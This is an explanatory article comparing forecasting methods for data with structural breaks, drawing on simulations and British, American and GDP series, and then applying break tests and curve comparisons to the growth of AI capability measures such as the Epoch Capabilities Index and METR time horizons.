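In a simulation, researchers generate the data themselves, so they know when the process changed and by how much. Economic series contain real changes, but the true process is unknown. Most studies of either kind report the relative MSFE, which is a method's MSFE divided by that of a forecast from the full sample. A value of 0.80 means the method's MSFE is 20% lower than the full-sample forecast's. Eklund and colleagues instead report ratios of root MSFEs, which can be squared to get the relative MSFE, so 0.90 becomes 0.81.

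### One jump at an unknown date

In one simulation by Eklund and colleagues, the mean jumps at observation 110. The forecaster predicts one step ahead from observation 100 to 150. The forecaster's model estimates a constant and the dependence of each value on the previous one, although there is no such dependence. The table shows averages over 500 artificial series. "Fast smoothing" is the average of three forecasts with discount factors of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. "Monitoring" shifts weight to a post-break model after an alarm.

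| Method | No jump | Jump of 0.4 | Jump of 0.8 | Jump of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Window averaging | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Rolling window of 60 | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Smoothing, discount factor 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Rolling window of 20 | 1.19 | 1.04 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Fast smoothing | 1.56 | 1.35 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

Fast smoothing raises the MSFE by 56% when nothing has changed, because a discount factor of 0.8 gives an effective sample size of only nine, too few to estimate two coefficients well. Window averaging raises the MSFE by 2% when there is no jump and reduces it by 38% after the largest one. Monitoring does not raise the MSFE when there is no jump, but it reduces it only a little after one because the alarm comes late.

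Pesaran and colleagues simulated 10,000 series for each combination of jump size and record length, with noise of variance 1. In the next table, the jump comes 90% of the way through a record of 100 or 200 observations, so 10 or 20 observations follow it. The first two methods estimate the date of the jump from the data. The "last quarter" weights assume only that the jump happened in the last quarter of the record.

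| Method | Jump 0.5, 10 since | Jump 1, 10 since | Jump 2, 10 since | Jump 0.5, 20 since | Jump 1, 20 since | Jump 2, 20 since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-break average | 1.03 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Estimated optimal weights | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Robust weights, last quarter | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Robust weights, all dates | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
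| Window averaging | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Smoothing, estimated discount factor | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Methods that estimate the break date are clearly more accurate than the others only when the jump is two standard deviations of the noise. A jump that large is easy to date, and the post-break average has a relative MSFE of 0.32 with only five observations after the jump in a record of 100. When the jump is one standard deviation, these methods need about 20 post-break observations to match the weights that use a rough date. When it is half a standard deviation, the post-break average is no better than the full-sample average even with 20 post-break observations.

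Much of the difficulty is finding the date of the break. With ten observations after a jump of 1, the post-break average has a relative MSFE of 0.60 if the forecaster knows the date and 0.75 if the forecaster has to estimate it from the data. A forecaster who knows the date from other information can therefore use the post-break window after smaller jumps than one who has to estimate it.

### Drift and repeated jumps

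Eklund and colleagues also derived a ranking for a mean that jumps at random times, with each jump adding to the last. In a long record, exponential smoothing has the lowest MSFE, followed by a rolling window that is short relative to the record, window averaging and the full-sample average. Outdated data adds 39% as much to the MSFE with window averaging as with the full-sample average. When the jump dates and sizes are fixed instead of random, they found no general ranking, because each method is best for some pattern of jumps.

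Their simulations of 300 observations confirm the ranking when jumps are frequent. When the mean has a 10% chance per period of moving by a random amount between −1 and 1, the relative MSFE is 0.14 for fast smoothing, 0.17 for a rolling window of 20 and 0.36 for window averaging. When the chance is 1%, smoothing with a discount factor of 0.95 does best, at 0.72, and fast smoothing does worst, at 0.83.

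The formula for the best discount factor under drift predicts this reversal. The variance of the steps is 0.033 in the first case, which gives a best discount factor of 0.83, close to the middle of the fast range. In the second case the variance is 0.0033 and the best discount factor is 0.94, close to the slow setting. The simulation supports exponential smoothing, but it shows that choosing the wrong discount factor can increase forecast error more than choosing a different method would.

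The result is less clear when the mean returns to a fixed centre, with each break replacing the old mean with a new random draw from the same distribution. Eklund and colleagues derive that smoothing is then the worst of the four methods, but they treat the mean in the forecast period as a new draw, which is rarely true if breaks are rare. In their own simulations with draws between −2 and 2 and a break every 100 periods on average, smoothing with a factor of 0.95 had the lowest relative MSFE, at 0.67, compared with 0.76 for window averaging. With draws between −0.4 and 0.4, neither method improved on using the full sample. Whether breaks accumulate therefore matters less for the next forecast than how long each regime lasts and how far the means differ.

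The length of the record also matters, because a forecaster has to estimate the discount factor from it. The next table comes from simulations by Pesaran and colleagues in which the mean drifts at a rate that makes 0.9 the ideal factor.

| Observations | Optimal weights, known drift | Smoothing, estimated factor | Robust weights, all dates | Post-break average, estimated date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
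| 50 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 200 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

With 50 observations, the robust weights do better than smoothing even though the mean drifts, because the sample is too small to estimate a discount factor well. With 200 observations, the estimate is good and smoothing comes close to the optimum. Looking for a break date does worst with 50 observations, but it still reduces the MSFE by about a third with 200.

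If the drift is so slow that the ideal factor is 0.98, no method lowers the MSFE by more than 2%, even with 200 observations, and the post-break average raises it by 9%.

### Letting the data choose the window

In 2017, Atsushi Inoue, Lu Jin and Barbara Rossi proposed a method for choosing the length of a rolling window. The ideal window would give the forecast closest to the true mean of the next outcome, but the forecaster doesn't know that mean. Their method replaces it with a reference forecast from a longer "pilot" window, in which the coefficients can change linearly over time. This makes the reference forecast less out of date than an ordinary average of the same data. The forecaster then picks the window whose forecast is closest to the reference.

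Djogbenou (2026), in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*, extends the method to factor models, which summarise many series by a few common factors and use those factors to forecast. The factors are estimated, and their relation to the individual series can change, so the choice of window affects the factor estimates as well as the forecasting equation. The extended method allows for changes in both the factors' relation to the series and their relation to the variable being forecast.

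Djogbenou tested it on 1,000 simulated data sets of 100 series each. In the unstable cases, the constant of the forecasting equation rises from 1 to 5 and the effect of the factor rises from 1 to 3, either abruptly halfway through the record or smoothly over its whole length. The figures below are again squares of the published root ratios. "Best possible" is the window a forecaster would choose if they knew the true mean.

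| Process | Observations | 2017 method | Extended method | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 100 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Abrupt change | 100 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Smooth change | 100 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Stable | 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Abrupt change | 500 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Smooth change | 500 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The extended method comes close to the best possible choice in all the unstable cases and does at most 4% worse in the stable ones. It works after an abrupt change even though its theory assumes smooth change. However, the simulated changes are very large, and half the record comes after the abrupt change. The comparison also puts the 2017 method at a disadvantage, because that method was designed for variables that the forecaster observes directly. The paper contains no test on real data.

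*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* combines the two families. Its method uses only recent data, like a rolling window, but adjusts the window length using tests for a break. The forecaster compares each window with every shorter one and keeps the longest that passes all the comparisons. For an average, the test statistic is the squared difference between the two windows' means.

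The permitted gap comes from a bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by resampling the data. The forecaster repeatedly draws samples with replacement, each the size of the shorter window, and computes the mean of each sample. The threshold is the 90th percentile of the squared gaps between these means and the original mean.

In the example with 80 old and 20 new observations and noise of variance 1, the threshold for the window of 20 is about 0.135. After a jump of 1, the full-sample mean differs from the mean of the last 20 observations by 0.8 on average. The square of this gap is 0.64, well above the threshold, so the comparison usually rejects the full sample. After a jump of 0.2, the average gap is 0.16, and the comparison keeps the full sample about 85% of the time, which is the better choice after so small a jump. But the method makes many such comparisons, so it can shorten the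 window by chance more often than the 90% level suggests.

Its simulations estimate Value-at-Risk, the loss a portfolio should exceed on only 5% of days. The data are 2,000 independent daily losses, and forecasting begins on day 501. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated Value-at-Risk, excluding the noise in the losses. The "fixed-threshold" method makes the same comparisons but sets the permitted gap by a formula.

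| Change in the losses | Bootstrap threshold | Fixed threshold | Window of 250 | Window of 750 | Full sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump in the mean | 0.019 | 0.072 | 0.028 | 0.071 | 0.125 |
| Two jumps in the mean | 0.059 | 0.373 | 0.156 | 0.393 | 0.503 |
| Two jumps in mean and variance | 0.043 | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.143 | 0.287 |

The bootstrap method is best in all three cases. The fixed-threshold method is much worse than a simple window of 250 observations in the first two, so testing for stability works only if the threshold suits the data. In those two cases the jumps are two to four standard deviations of the noise and at least 600 observations follow each, which favors any method that looks for breaks. The shortest competing window had 250 observations, and a shorter one would have adapted faster. On financial data, both stability-based methods had lower cumulative losses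 than fixed windows and reacted sooner to the 2008 crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic.

### British and American economic series

Unstable parameters are common in economic data, but estimates of how common vary. In 1996, James Stock and Mark Watson examined forecasting models for many US series and, according to Eklund and colleagues, found instability in a substantial proportion. Eklund and colleagues found breaks in 33 of 94 British series between 1977 and 2008, but in only six of 97 American series between 1960 and 2008. Boot and Pick applied their stricter test to many macroeconomic series and found that breaks relevant for forecasting occur much less often than existing tests indicate.

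Eklund and colleagues then forecast all 191 quarterly series, including those in which they had found no break. Each model predicts a series' next value from its current one, after the series has been transformed to make it stationary. The table gives the median relative MSFE across the series, so a value below 1 means the method improved the forecasts for at least half of them. The rolling windows cover 40 or 60 quarters.

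| Method | UK 1992–99 | UK 2000–08 | US 1975–86 | US 1986–97 | US 1998–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window averaging | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Smoothing, discount factor 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.09 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| Rolling window of 40 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Rolling window of 60 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| Monitoring | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
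| Fast smoothing | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.47 | 1.35 | 1.22 |

Window averaging lowered the MSFE by about 10% for the typical British series. The gain was statistically significant for 17 series (18%) in the first period and 22 (23%) in the second. About five significant gains would be expected by chance. Window averaging did significantly worse than the full sample for one series in each period.

In the United States, the same method significantly improved forecasts for no series in the first period and made them significantly worse for 12. In the second period it improved seven and worsened two, and in the third it improved 13 and worsened none. The first American forecasts used only 15 years of data, which may explain why discounting reduced accuracy so much early on.

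Monitoring did not change forecast accuracy for the median series, probably because it never detected a break in most of them. It still significantly improved forecasts for 12 to 14 British series in each period. Although Eklund and colleagues had proposed this form of monitoring, they concluded that methods that simply discount past data are preferable.

These results mostly agree with the simulations. Window averaging improves accuracy moderately when there are breaks and usually reduces it only slightly when there are none. Fast smoothing is risky in both the simulations and the economic data. In the last American period, its root MSFE ranged from a third of the full-sample figure for one series to almost 16 times that figure for another, while the root MSFE of window averaging stayed between 0.51 and 1.11 times the full-sample figure.

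In the simulations where fast smoothing ranks first, the mean wanders ever further from its starting point. Those results do not carry over to the economic series, because the transformation removes most such wandering. The methods might therefore rank differently in forecasts of untransformed levels.

Eklund and colleagues fixed the discount factors in advance, so the poor results for fast smoothing do not show how discounting performs when the rate is chosen from the data. Giraitis and colleagues chose the rate from past forecast errors and report that this performed well on 97 US macroeconomic series.

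### GDP growth and the yield curve

Pesaran and colleagues forecast GDP growth from the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their data begin in 1979, and the forecasts cover 1994 to 2009. The table shows the GDP-weighted average of relative MSFEs across the nine countries. The discounted regressions are a version of exponential smoothing for models with explanatory variables.

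| Method | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust weights, all dates | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Window averaging | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Estimated optimal weights | 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Post-break window | 1.11 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Discounted regression, one rate for all countries | 0.88 | 1.15 | 1.16 | 1.45 |
| Discounted regression, a rate for each country | 2.61 | 1.19 | 1.31 | 1.30 |

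The post-break window gives less accurate forecasts than the full sample at every horizon, as expected from the simulations when breaks are hard to date. The robust weights lower the MSFE by about 10% up to two quarters ahead, and these gains are statistically significant. When every country counts equally, the gain at two quarters falls to 5%, so the larger economies account for much of the original gain.

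The discounted regression with a separate rate for each country has 2.6 times the MSFE of the full sample one quarter ahead. Pesaran and colleagues chose each rate once, by its performance over the 40 quarters up to the end of 1993, and kept it for the next 16 years. Forty past errors are evidently a weak basis for choosing a rate that will stay fixed. Under Giraitis and colleagues' procedure, the rate would have been chosen again every quarter. Averaging the nine rates removed the problem at one quarter ahead but not at longer horizons.

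The averages over 1994–2009 also hide large differences between periods. Four quarters ahead, the robust weights had a relative MSFE of 0.80 in 1994–2000, 1.32 in 2001–2006 and 0.98 in 2007–2009. The financial crisis dominates the overall scores. The 12 quarters from 2007 to 2009 are less than a fifth of the period but contribute about 55% of the full-sample forecast's total squared error one quarter ahead.

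### A large break with a known date

The COVID-19 pandemic caused a large break that was easy to date. *Fast Forecasting of Unstable Data Streams for On-Demand Service Platforms* (Hu, Rombouts and Wilms, 2024) forecasts hourly demand for a delivery company in 294 areas of the United Kingdom between January 2019 and March 2021. Its method checks for breaks in the size of recent forecast errors instead of in demand itself. The practical advantage is that a change in demand that the model already handles well triggers no alarm. After an alarm, the method combines the full-sample forecast with one from post-break data.

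From April 2020 to March 2021, the competing methods were on average between 1% and 20% less accurate than the method that looks for breaks. The gap was 1% for a standard package of exponential smoothing models without break detection, and 20% for a naive rule that estimates no parameters. Hourly data supply more than 700 observations a month, which is very favorable for detecting breaks but also lets exponential smoothing quickly reduce the weight it gives to data from before a break. According to Hu and colleagues, adding break detection to the smoothing models and to two other competitors could improve them substantially.

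The break-based method had a larger advantage in computing time. Its fastest version updated the forecasts for all areas more than 45 times as fast as the smoothing package.

### Why combining often does as well as choosing

If a forecaster uses a test to choose between the full sample and the post-break data, a wrong result puts all the weight on the worse forecast. Wrong results are most likely when the jump is moderate. Combining the two forecasts avoids putting all the weight on the worse one.

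The next table shows how much this matters in the example with 80 old and 20 new observations, assuming that the break date is known and the noise has variance 1. "Choice by test" uses the post-break average if Chow's test is significant at the 5% level and the full-sample average otherwise. The weighted mix is Boot and Pick's combination, with weights based on the test statistic. All figures are excess MSFEs.

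| Jump | Full-sample average | Post-break average | Choice by test | Equal mix | Weighted mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.029 |
| 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.041 |
| 0.5 | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.057 |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.180 | 0.057 |

At a jump of 0.25, choosing by test does worse than always using the full sample or always using the post-break data. The test tends to find a break when noise has exaggerated the jump, which is also when the post-break average is unusually far from the truth. An equal mix of the two averages needs no test and reduces the excess to 0.030, but at a jump of 1 it has the disadvantage of still giving half the weight to a badly outdated average. The weighted mix never does much worse than the better of the two averages, and it beats choosing by test at every jump in the table except zero.

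Window averaging also combines forecasts, and the estimation errors of its different windows partly cancel. The gain is limited because a few long windows always keep some outdated data in the forecast. In the simulations, window averaging therefore stays at 0.70 or 0.71 after the jump of 2, while methods that find the break date reach about 0.25.

A 2009 review by Todd Clark and Michael McCracken, quoted by Eklund and colleagues, reached similar conclusions. Over many models, variables and horizons, averages of several models were consistently among the best methods, and fixed rolling windows and discounted least squares were consistently among the worst. Clark and McCracken also warned that the difficulty of finding and dating breaks may cancel the gain from using post-break data.

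### Contests on series with known breaks

Many tests of these methods use series in which someone has already found a break. Pesaran and colleagues chose the yield curve partly because earlier studies suggested that its relation to growth had changed. Simulated series with a built-in jump are also selected for having a break. These tests can show how well a method adapts after a break, but they don't measure its losses on series where nothing changed.

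It also tends to exaggerate the typical gain. Researchers find large breaks more easily than small ones, and post-break estimation works best when breaks are large. Researchers also use later data to find breaks. Eklund and colleagues point out that their break tests used the full record, which no forecaster would have had at the time. Someone who selected the 33 British series with breaks and re-estimated each model from the break date would be using information from the future.

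Whether a method is worth using can depend on how often breaks occur. For example, a method might lower the MSFE by 20% on series with a break and raise it by 2% on the others. The average MSFE ratio would then fall by almost 6% if breaks were as common as in the British data, but rise by about 0.6% if they were as rare as in the American data.

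## Whether AI capability sped up, and which curve forecast it

The best-documented candidate for a break in AI capability is a speed-up in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in 2024. Epoch AI looked for a break in the scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept only the 17 frontier models, each of which beat every earlier model. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at an estimated date. To choose that date, it tried 5,000 dates, excluding the ends of the record, and picked the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals.

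The best-fitting date for the break was 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before it and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, an increase of 85%. The same method detected a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

### One line or two

Two segments always fit at least as well as one line, so Epoch AI compared them by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for every parameter:

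$$\text{BIC} = n\ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n} + k\ln n.$$

Here *n* is the number of points, RSS the sum of squared residuals and *k* the number of parameters. A lower BIC is better. The single line has two parameters, and the two-segment line has four: a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break. The second segment reduces the RSS from about 237 to 138, which lowers the first term by 9.2, while the two extra parameters add 5.7. The BIC therefore falls by about 3.5, from 50.4 to 47.0.

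Half of that gap is roughly the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which measures how much more probable the data are under one model than under the other:

$$e^{3.5/2} \approx 5.7.$$

If the two models were equally likely at first, the two-segment line now has a probability of 85%. This is moderate evidence, and probably a little weaker than it looks, because the BIC counts the break date as one ordinary parameter even though a search over thousands of dates has more chances to fit noise. The F-statistic at the chosen date is 10.0, which exceeds the critical values given earlier for a searched date. Those run from 8.68 to 9.71, depending on how much of the record the search leaves out, but they apply to means in long records, not to trend lines through 17 points.

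Epoch AI also resampled the data and refitted the lines many times. The two-segment line had the lower BIC in about 80% of the resampled frontier series. The 90% intervals were:

| Quantity | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the change, points a year | 6 | 11 |
| Slope after the change, points a year | 13 | 18 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Date of the change | 17 March 2023 | 19 August 2024 |

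The speed-up is thus better established than its date, which could fall anywhere in a 17-month period. The slope before the change depends heavily on a few old models with uncertain scores. Gopher, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contribute about three quarters of the squared residuals, and the 90% interval for Gopher runs from 82 to 110. Epoch AI reports that excluding models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions.

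All these figures compare a kink with a constant slope. Epoch AI left the comparison with smooth exponential growth for later. A quadratic curve, whose slope rises steadily, gives an idea of how that comparison might turn out. Fitted to the same 17 points, it has a BIC of about 48.6, so the Bayes factor in favour of the kink is only a little over 2. The data are therefore much weaker evidence for the form of the acceleration than for its existence.

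### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI took up the question of form four months later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves by how well they predicted data that they had not been fitted to. With *y* for the score and *t* for time in years, the curves are:

| Curve | Formula | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $a + bt$ | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | Constant within each group |
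| Piecewise line | One line or two segments, chosen by BIC | Constant, with at most one change |
| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$ with $p>1$ | Rises |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | $a + b/(t_0-t)$ | Becomes infinite at $t_0$ |

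Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the earliest ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The reasoning split lets both the level and the slope of the trend change when such models appear, whereas the segments of Epoch AI's earlier fit had to meet, so the level could not jump.

The study applies the curves to four measures. Two are the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Another combines several mathematics benchmarks, from competition problems to the research-level questions of FrontierMath. To put all models on one scale, as the ECI does, Epoch AI assumed that model *i* answers question *j* correctly with probability

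$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ the question's difficulty and $a_j$ how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With $a_j = 1$, a model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance. Epoch AI built the fourth measure in a similar way from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI scored the curves using expanding-window validation. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024, recorded the curve's errors on later models, then added one observation and repeated the procedure. The first cut-offs for the other measures were between January 2024 and January 2025. Before seeing the results, Epoch AI chose the errors on models released within six months of each cut-off as its main criterion.

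The reasoning split did best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Its line for reasoning models began with a jump and rose two to three times as fast as its line for other models. But several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, and Epoch AI concludes that it cannot determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML V2, the single straight line did best.

Besides record-setting models, Epoch AI tried the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also tried two series of daily values, because frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. The main conclusions held in every version. To judge how close the runners-up were, Epoch AI dropped single observations or short stretches of data, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the leading curve in at least 5% of these trials. It describes this as an approximate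 technique, not a formal test.

This is better evidence than a good fit to the past, but it is not a record of real forecasts. Epoch AI chose the curves in 2026, after reasoning models had appeared and done well. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to include a separate line for them. The test period, June 2024 to April 2026, was also short. It contains only three full six-month periods that do not overlap, so the many scored forecasts share most of their outcomes. Six months is also too short for the curves to diverge much.

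Epoch AI also restricted the smooth curves to constant or rising growth, so none of them could level off. The study could therefore detect an acceleration and compare different kinds of acceleration, but it did not test whether progress is about to slow.

WeirdML V2 may differ because models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and because developers have not concentrated on this kind of work. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models to succeed. The speed-up may be smaller in work that is harder to check.

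### Doubling times that depend on the starting date

METR's own estimates point the same way. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, the time horizon still had a doubling time of 196 days over the whole series, exactly as before, although the points followed a straight line slightly less closely. The estimates for later starting dates were much shorter:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
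|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

If the growth rate were constant, changing the starting date would change the estimate only because of noise. Either a break or smooth acceleration would produce a steady decline like this one. However, the three estimates are not independent, because each period contains the next, and the last estimate uses the fewest models. Choosing the period after looking at the chart also amounts to an informal search for a break date.

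A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, with data up to April 2026, gives METR's doubling times as about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. New models have thus slightly shortened the long-run estimate and barely changed the one since 2023.

AI capability has recently grown fast on tasks other than METR's too. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and other programming tests. These horizons were between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months, while the horizon on METR's own tasks had doubled about every four months since 2024. However, these figures describe the current rate, which does not by itself show that growth used to be slower.

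### A break in one measure and not in another

A more recent result shows how much can depend on the choice of measure. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models design machine-learning experiments. The model under test chooses the experiments, and a second AI system, the same for every model, writes the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. The standard for each of the eight tasks is the best attempt by a human expert.

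Jaffe and Sherburn score the same attempts in two ways. The compute multiplier compares how much computing time the expert and the model need to reach the same result. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model 10, the multiplier is 2. The performance multiplier compares only the final results, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert's gets 1.

They then searched for a break in the logarithm of each measure. At every release date with at least three models on either side, they fitted separate lines before and after and computed the F-statistic. The usual critical values do not apply to trend lines, so they compared the largest F with the largest from the same search on each of 3,000 artificial series, which they made by adding resampled residuals to a single fitted line.

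| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Date with the largest F | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Largest F | 26.5 | 7.2 |
| Chance of so large an F without a break | Below 0.1% | 12% |
| Doubling time before | 14.0 months | 14.6 months throughout |
| Doubling time after | 3.0 months | 14.6 months throughout |

The break in the compute multiplier is statistically strong. The 95% interval for the new doubling time, 1.7 to 5.0 months, allows for uncertainty about the break date. The old doubling time is much less certain, with an interval of 6.6 to 54 months, because only six of the 17 frontier models are older than GPT-5.2, which was released on the break date. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled tasks and attempts, the break fell on that date in 48% of cases and usually on a neighbouring release in the rest. They also varied how they calculated the multiplier,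 and a significant break remained in at least 91% of resampled series under every variation except leaving out the two newest models, which lowered the share to 82%.

Only one of the two measures sped up, though both come from the same experiments, probably because results improve quickly at the start of an attempt and slowly near the end. If the expert spends the last 20 hours on a small improvement, a model that becomes slightly better can match the expert's result in half the time. Steady progress in results can therefore appear as a sudden acceleration in time saved. From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose from 0.70 to 1.14, while the compute multiplier rose from 0.28 to 2.30. The compute multiplier may still be the more useful measure for someone who wants to know how far AI can stretch a research budget, but its break does not show that the models began to improve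 faster in general.

The ECI supports this reading. The compute multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index before December 2025 and with every 4.6 points afterwards. The relation between the two measures changed, while the ECI kept rising at about the same pace. The test could not detect the 2024 change, because the search required three models on each side of a break and the frontier series contains only two from before autumn 2024, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

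### Why growth may have changed in 2024

The timing of the speed-up does not obviously fit the usual explanation, which is reasoning models. The best break date is five months before the release of o1-preview, and the 90% interval ends on 19 August 2024, also before the release.

The method may account for much of this difference. In its update of September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to 13 record-setting reasoning models and 10 record-setting models of the older kind. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6. When the reasoning line begins, on 12 September 2024, it is already 4.7 points above the other. Two segments that have to meet cannot reproduce this jump and can only start the steeper rise earlier. If both of Epoch AI's lines are extended backwards, they cross in early February 2024, seven months before the reasoning line begins.

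One entry in the data also made the estimated date too early. The table used for the original fit lists Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro once, with a score of 132.3 and a date in May 2024. The newer table lists two versions, one from May with a score of 127.2 and one from September with 132.7, so the record for early summer 2024 belongs to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 130.0. Making this one substitution in the 17 points moves the best-fitting date to about 10 May and raises the Bayes factor from 5.7 to about 11.

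Even so, reasoning models cannot fully explain the acceleration, because models without reasoning also improved faster in 2024. The best score among these models rose by only 0.3 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11.1 points over the next year, up to GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year hides this change. Part of the change may be an accident of timing, since GPT-4 was far ahead when it appeared and other developers needed a year to catch up. Epoch AI itself warns that the division between reasoning and non-reasoning models is not clean. Around the same time, developers began to use more computing power when running models and relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers.

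### A temporary speed-up

The argument that the faster pace will not last also rests on reinforcement learning. Developers began with very little of it, so they could increase it enormously while adding little to the total computing power used for training. Suppose it takes up 0.1% of the computing power used to train a model. A hundredfold increase adds about 10% to the total, but another hundredfold increase multiplies the total by about ten. If progress since 2024 came from the early part of this expansion, the pace should fall back once reinforcement learning accounts for a large share of training.

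The philosopher Toby Ord put numbers on this argument in October 2025. He estimated that developers had already scaled up reinforcement learning by a factor of about a million while at most doubling the total cost of training. Scaling it up by another factor of a million would multiply that cost by a million, which nobody could pay. If he is right, the slope did change in 2024, but it will soon change again, downwards. Extending the new slope for many years would then be the same mistake as ignoring the 2024 break.

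Everyone agrees that the mechanism behind this argument exists, but the timing is a weak point. Epoch AI's notes suggest that the period when reinforcement learning was easy to expand ended early for at least one developer. According to the notes, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, used about 10% as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for the earlier training stage. For xAI's Grok 4, released that July, a launch slide implied 100%. Yet the ECI frontier kept rising at its new rate for more than a year after that. Other developers may still have had room to expand, or they may have found ways to get more out of the same amount of training. Some forecasters expected a return to the old pace in 2026 or 2027, and much of that period is still ahead.

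### Stacked S-curves

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, go further and argue that progress may level off altogether. An S-curve is almost exponential at first, grows fastest at its inflection point and then flattens towards a ceiling, so it is practically impossible to tell from an exponential until the inflection is near. Their strongest argument is that a technology often improves through a series of such curves. If each new method multiplies what earlier ones achieved, the total can look exponential for years even though the gains from each method are levelling off. Anyone who extends the exponential is therefore assuming, usually without saying so, that another breakthrough will arrive in time.

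They describe a model's time horizon as the product of two components:

$$h = \gamma_1 \, b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr),$$

where *d* is the release date, *b* the S-curve of the basic model and *r* the S-curve of reasoning, which is zero for models without it. For a simplified version with many evenly spaced S-curves, they prove that growth starts out exponential, slows as each component passes its inflection and stops after the last one. Fitted to METR's data, the basic model had its inflection on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was due to reach its own on 6 June 2026. They also fitted a single S-curve to the 15 record-setting models up to November 2025. Its inflection, on 6 June 2025, was already in the past.

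The single S-curve fits those 15 horizons best, with a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential and 204 for the two-component model. But the errors are measured in minutes, so the few longest horizons dominate, and only the single curve was fitted to minimise this error. METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for this reason. They also say that they measured all the errors on the data used for fitting, and that continued exponential growth remains plausible. They aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to replace it with their own.

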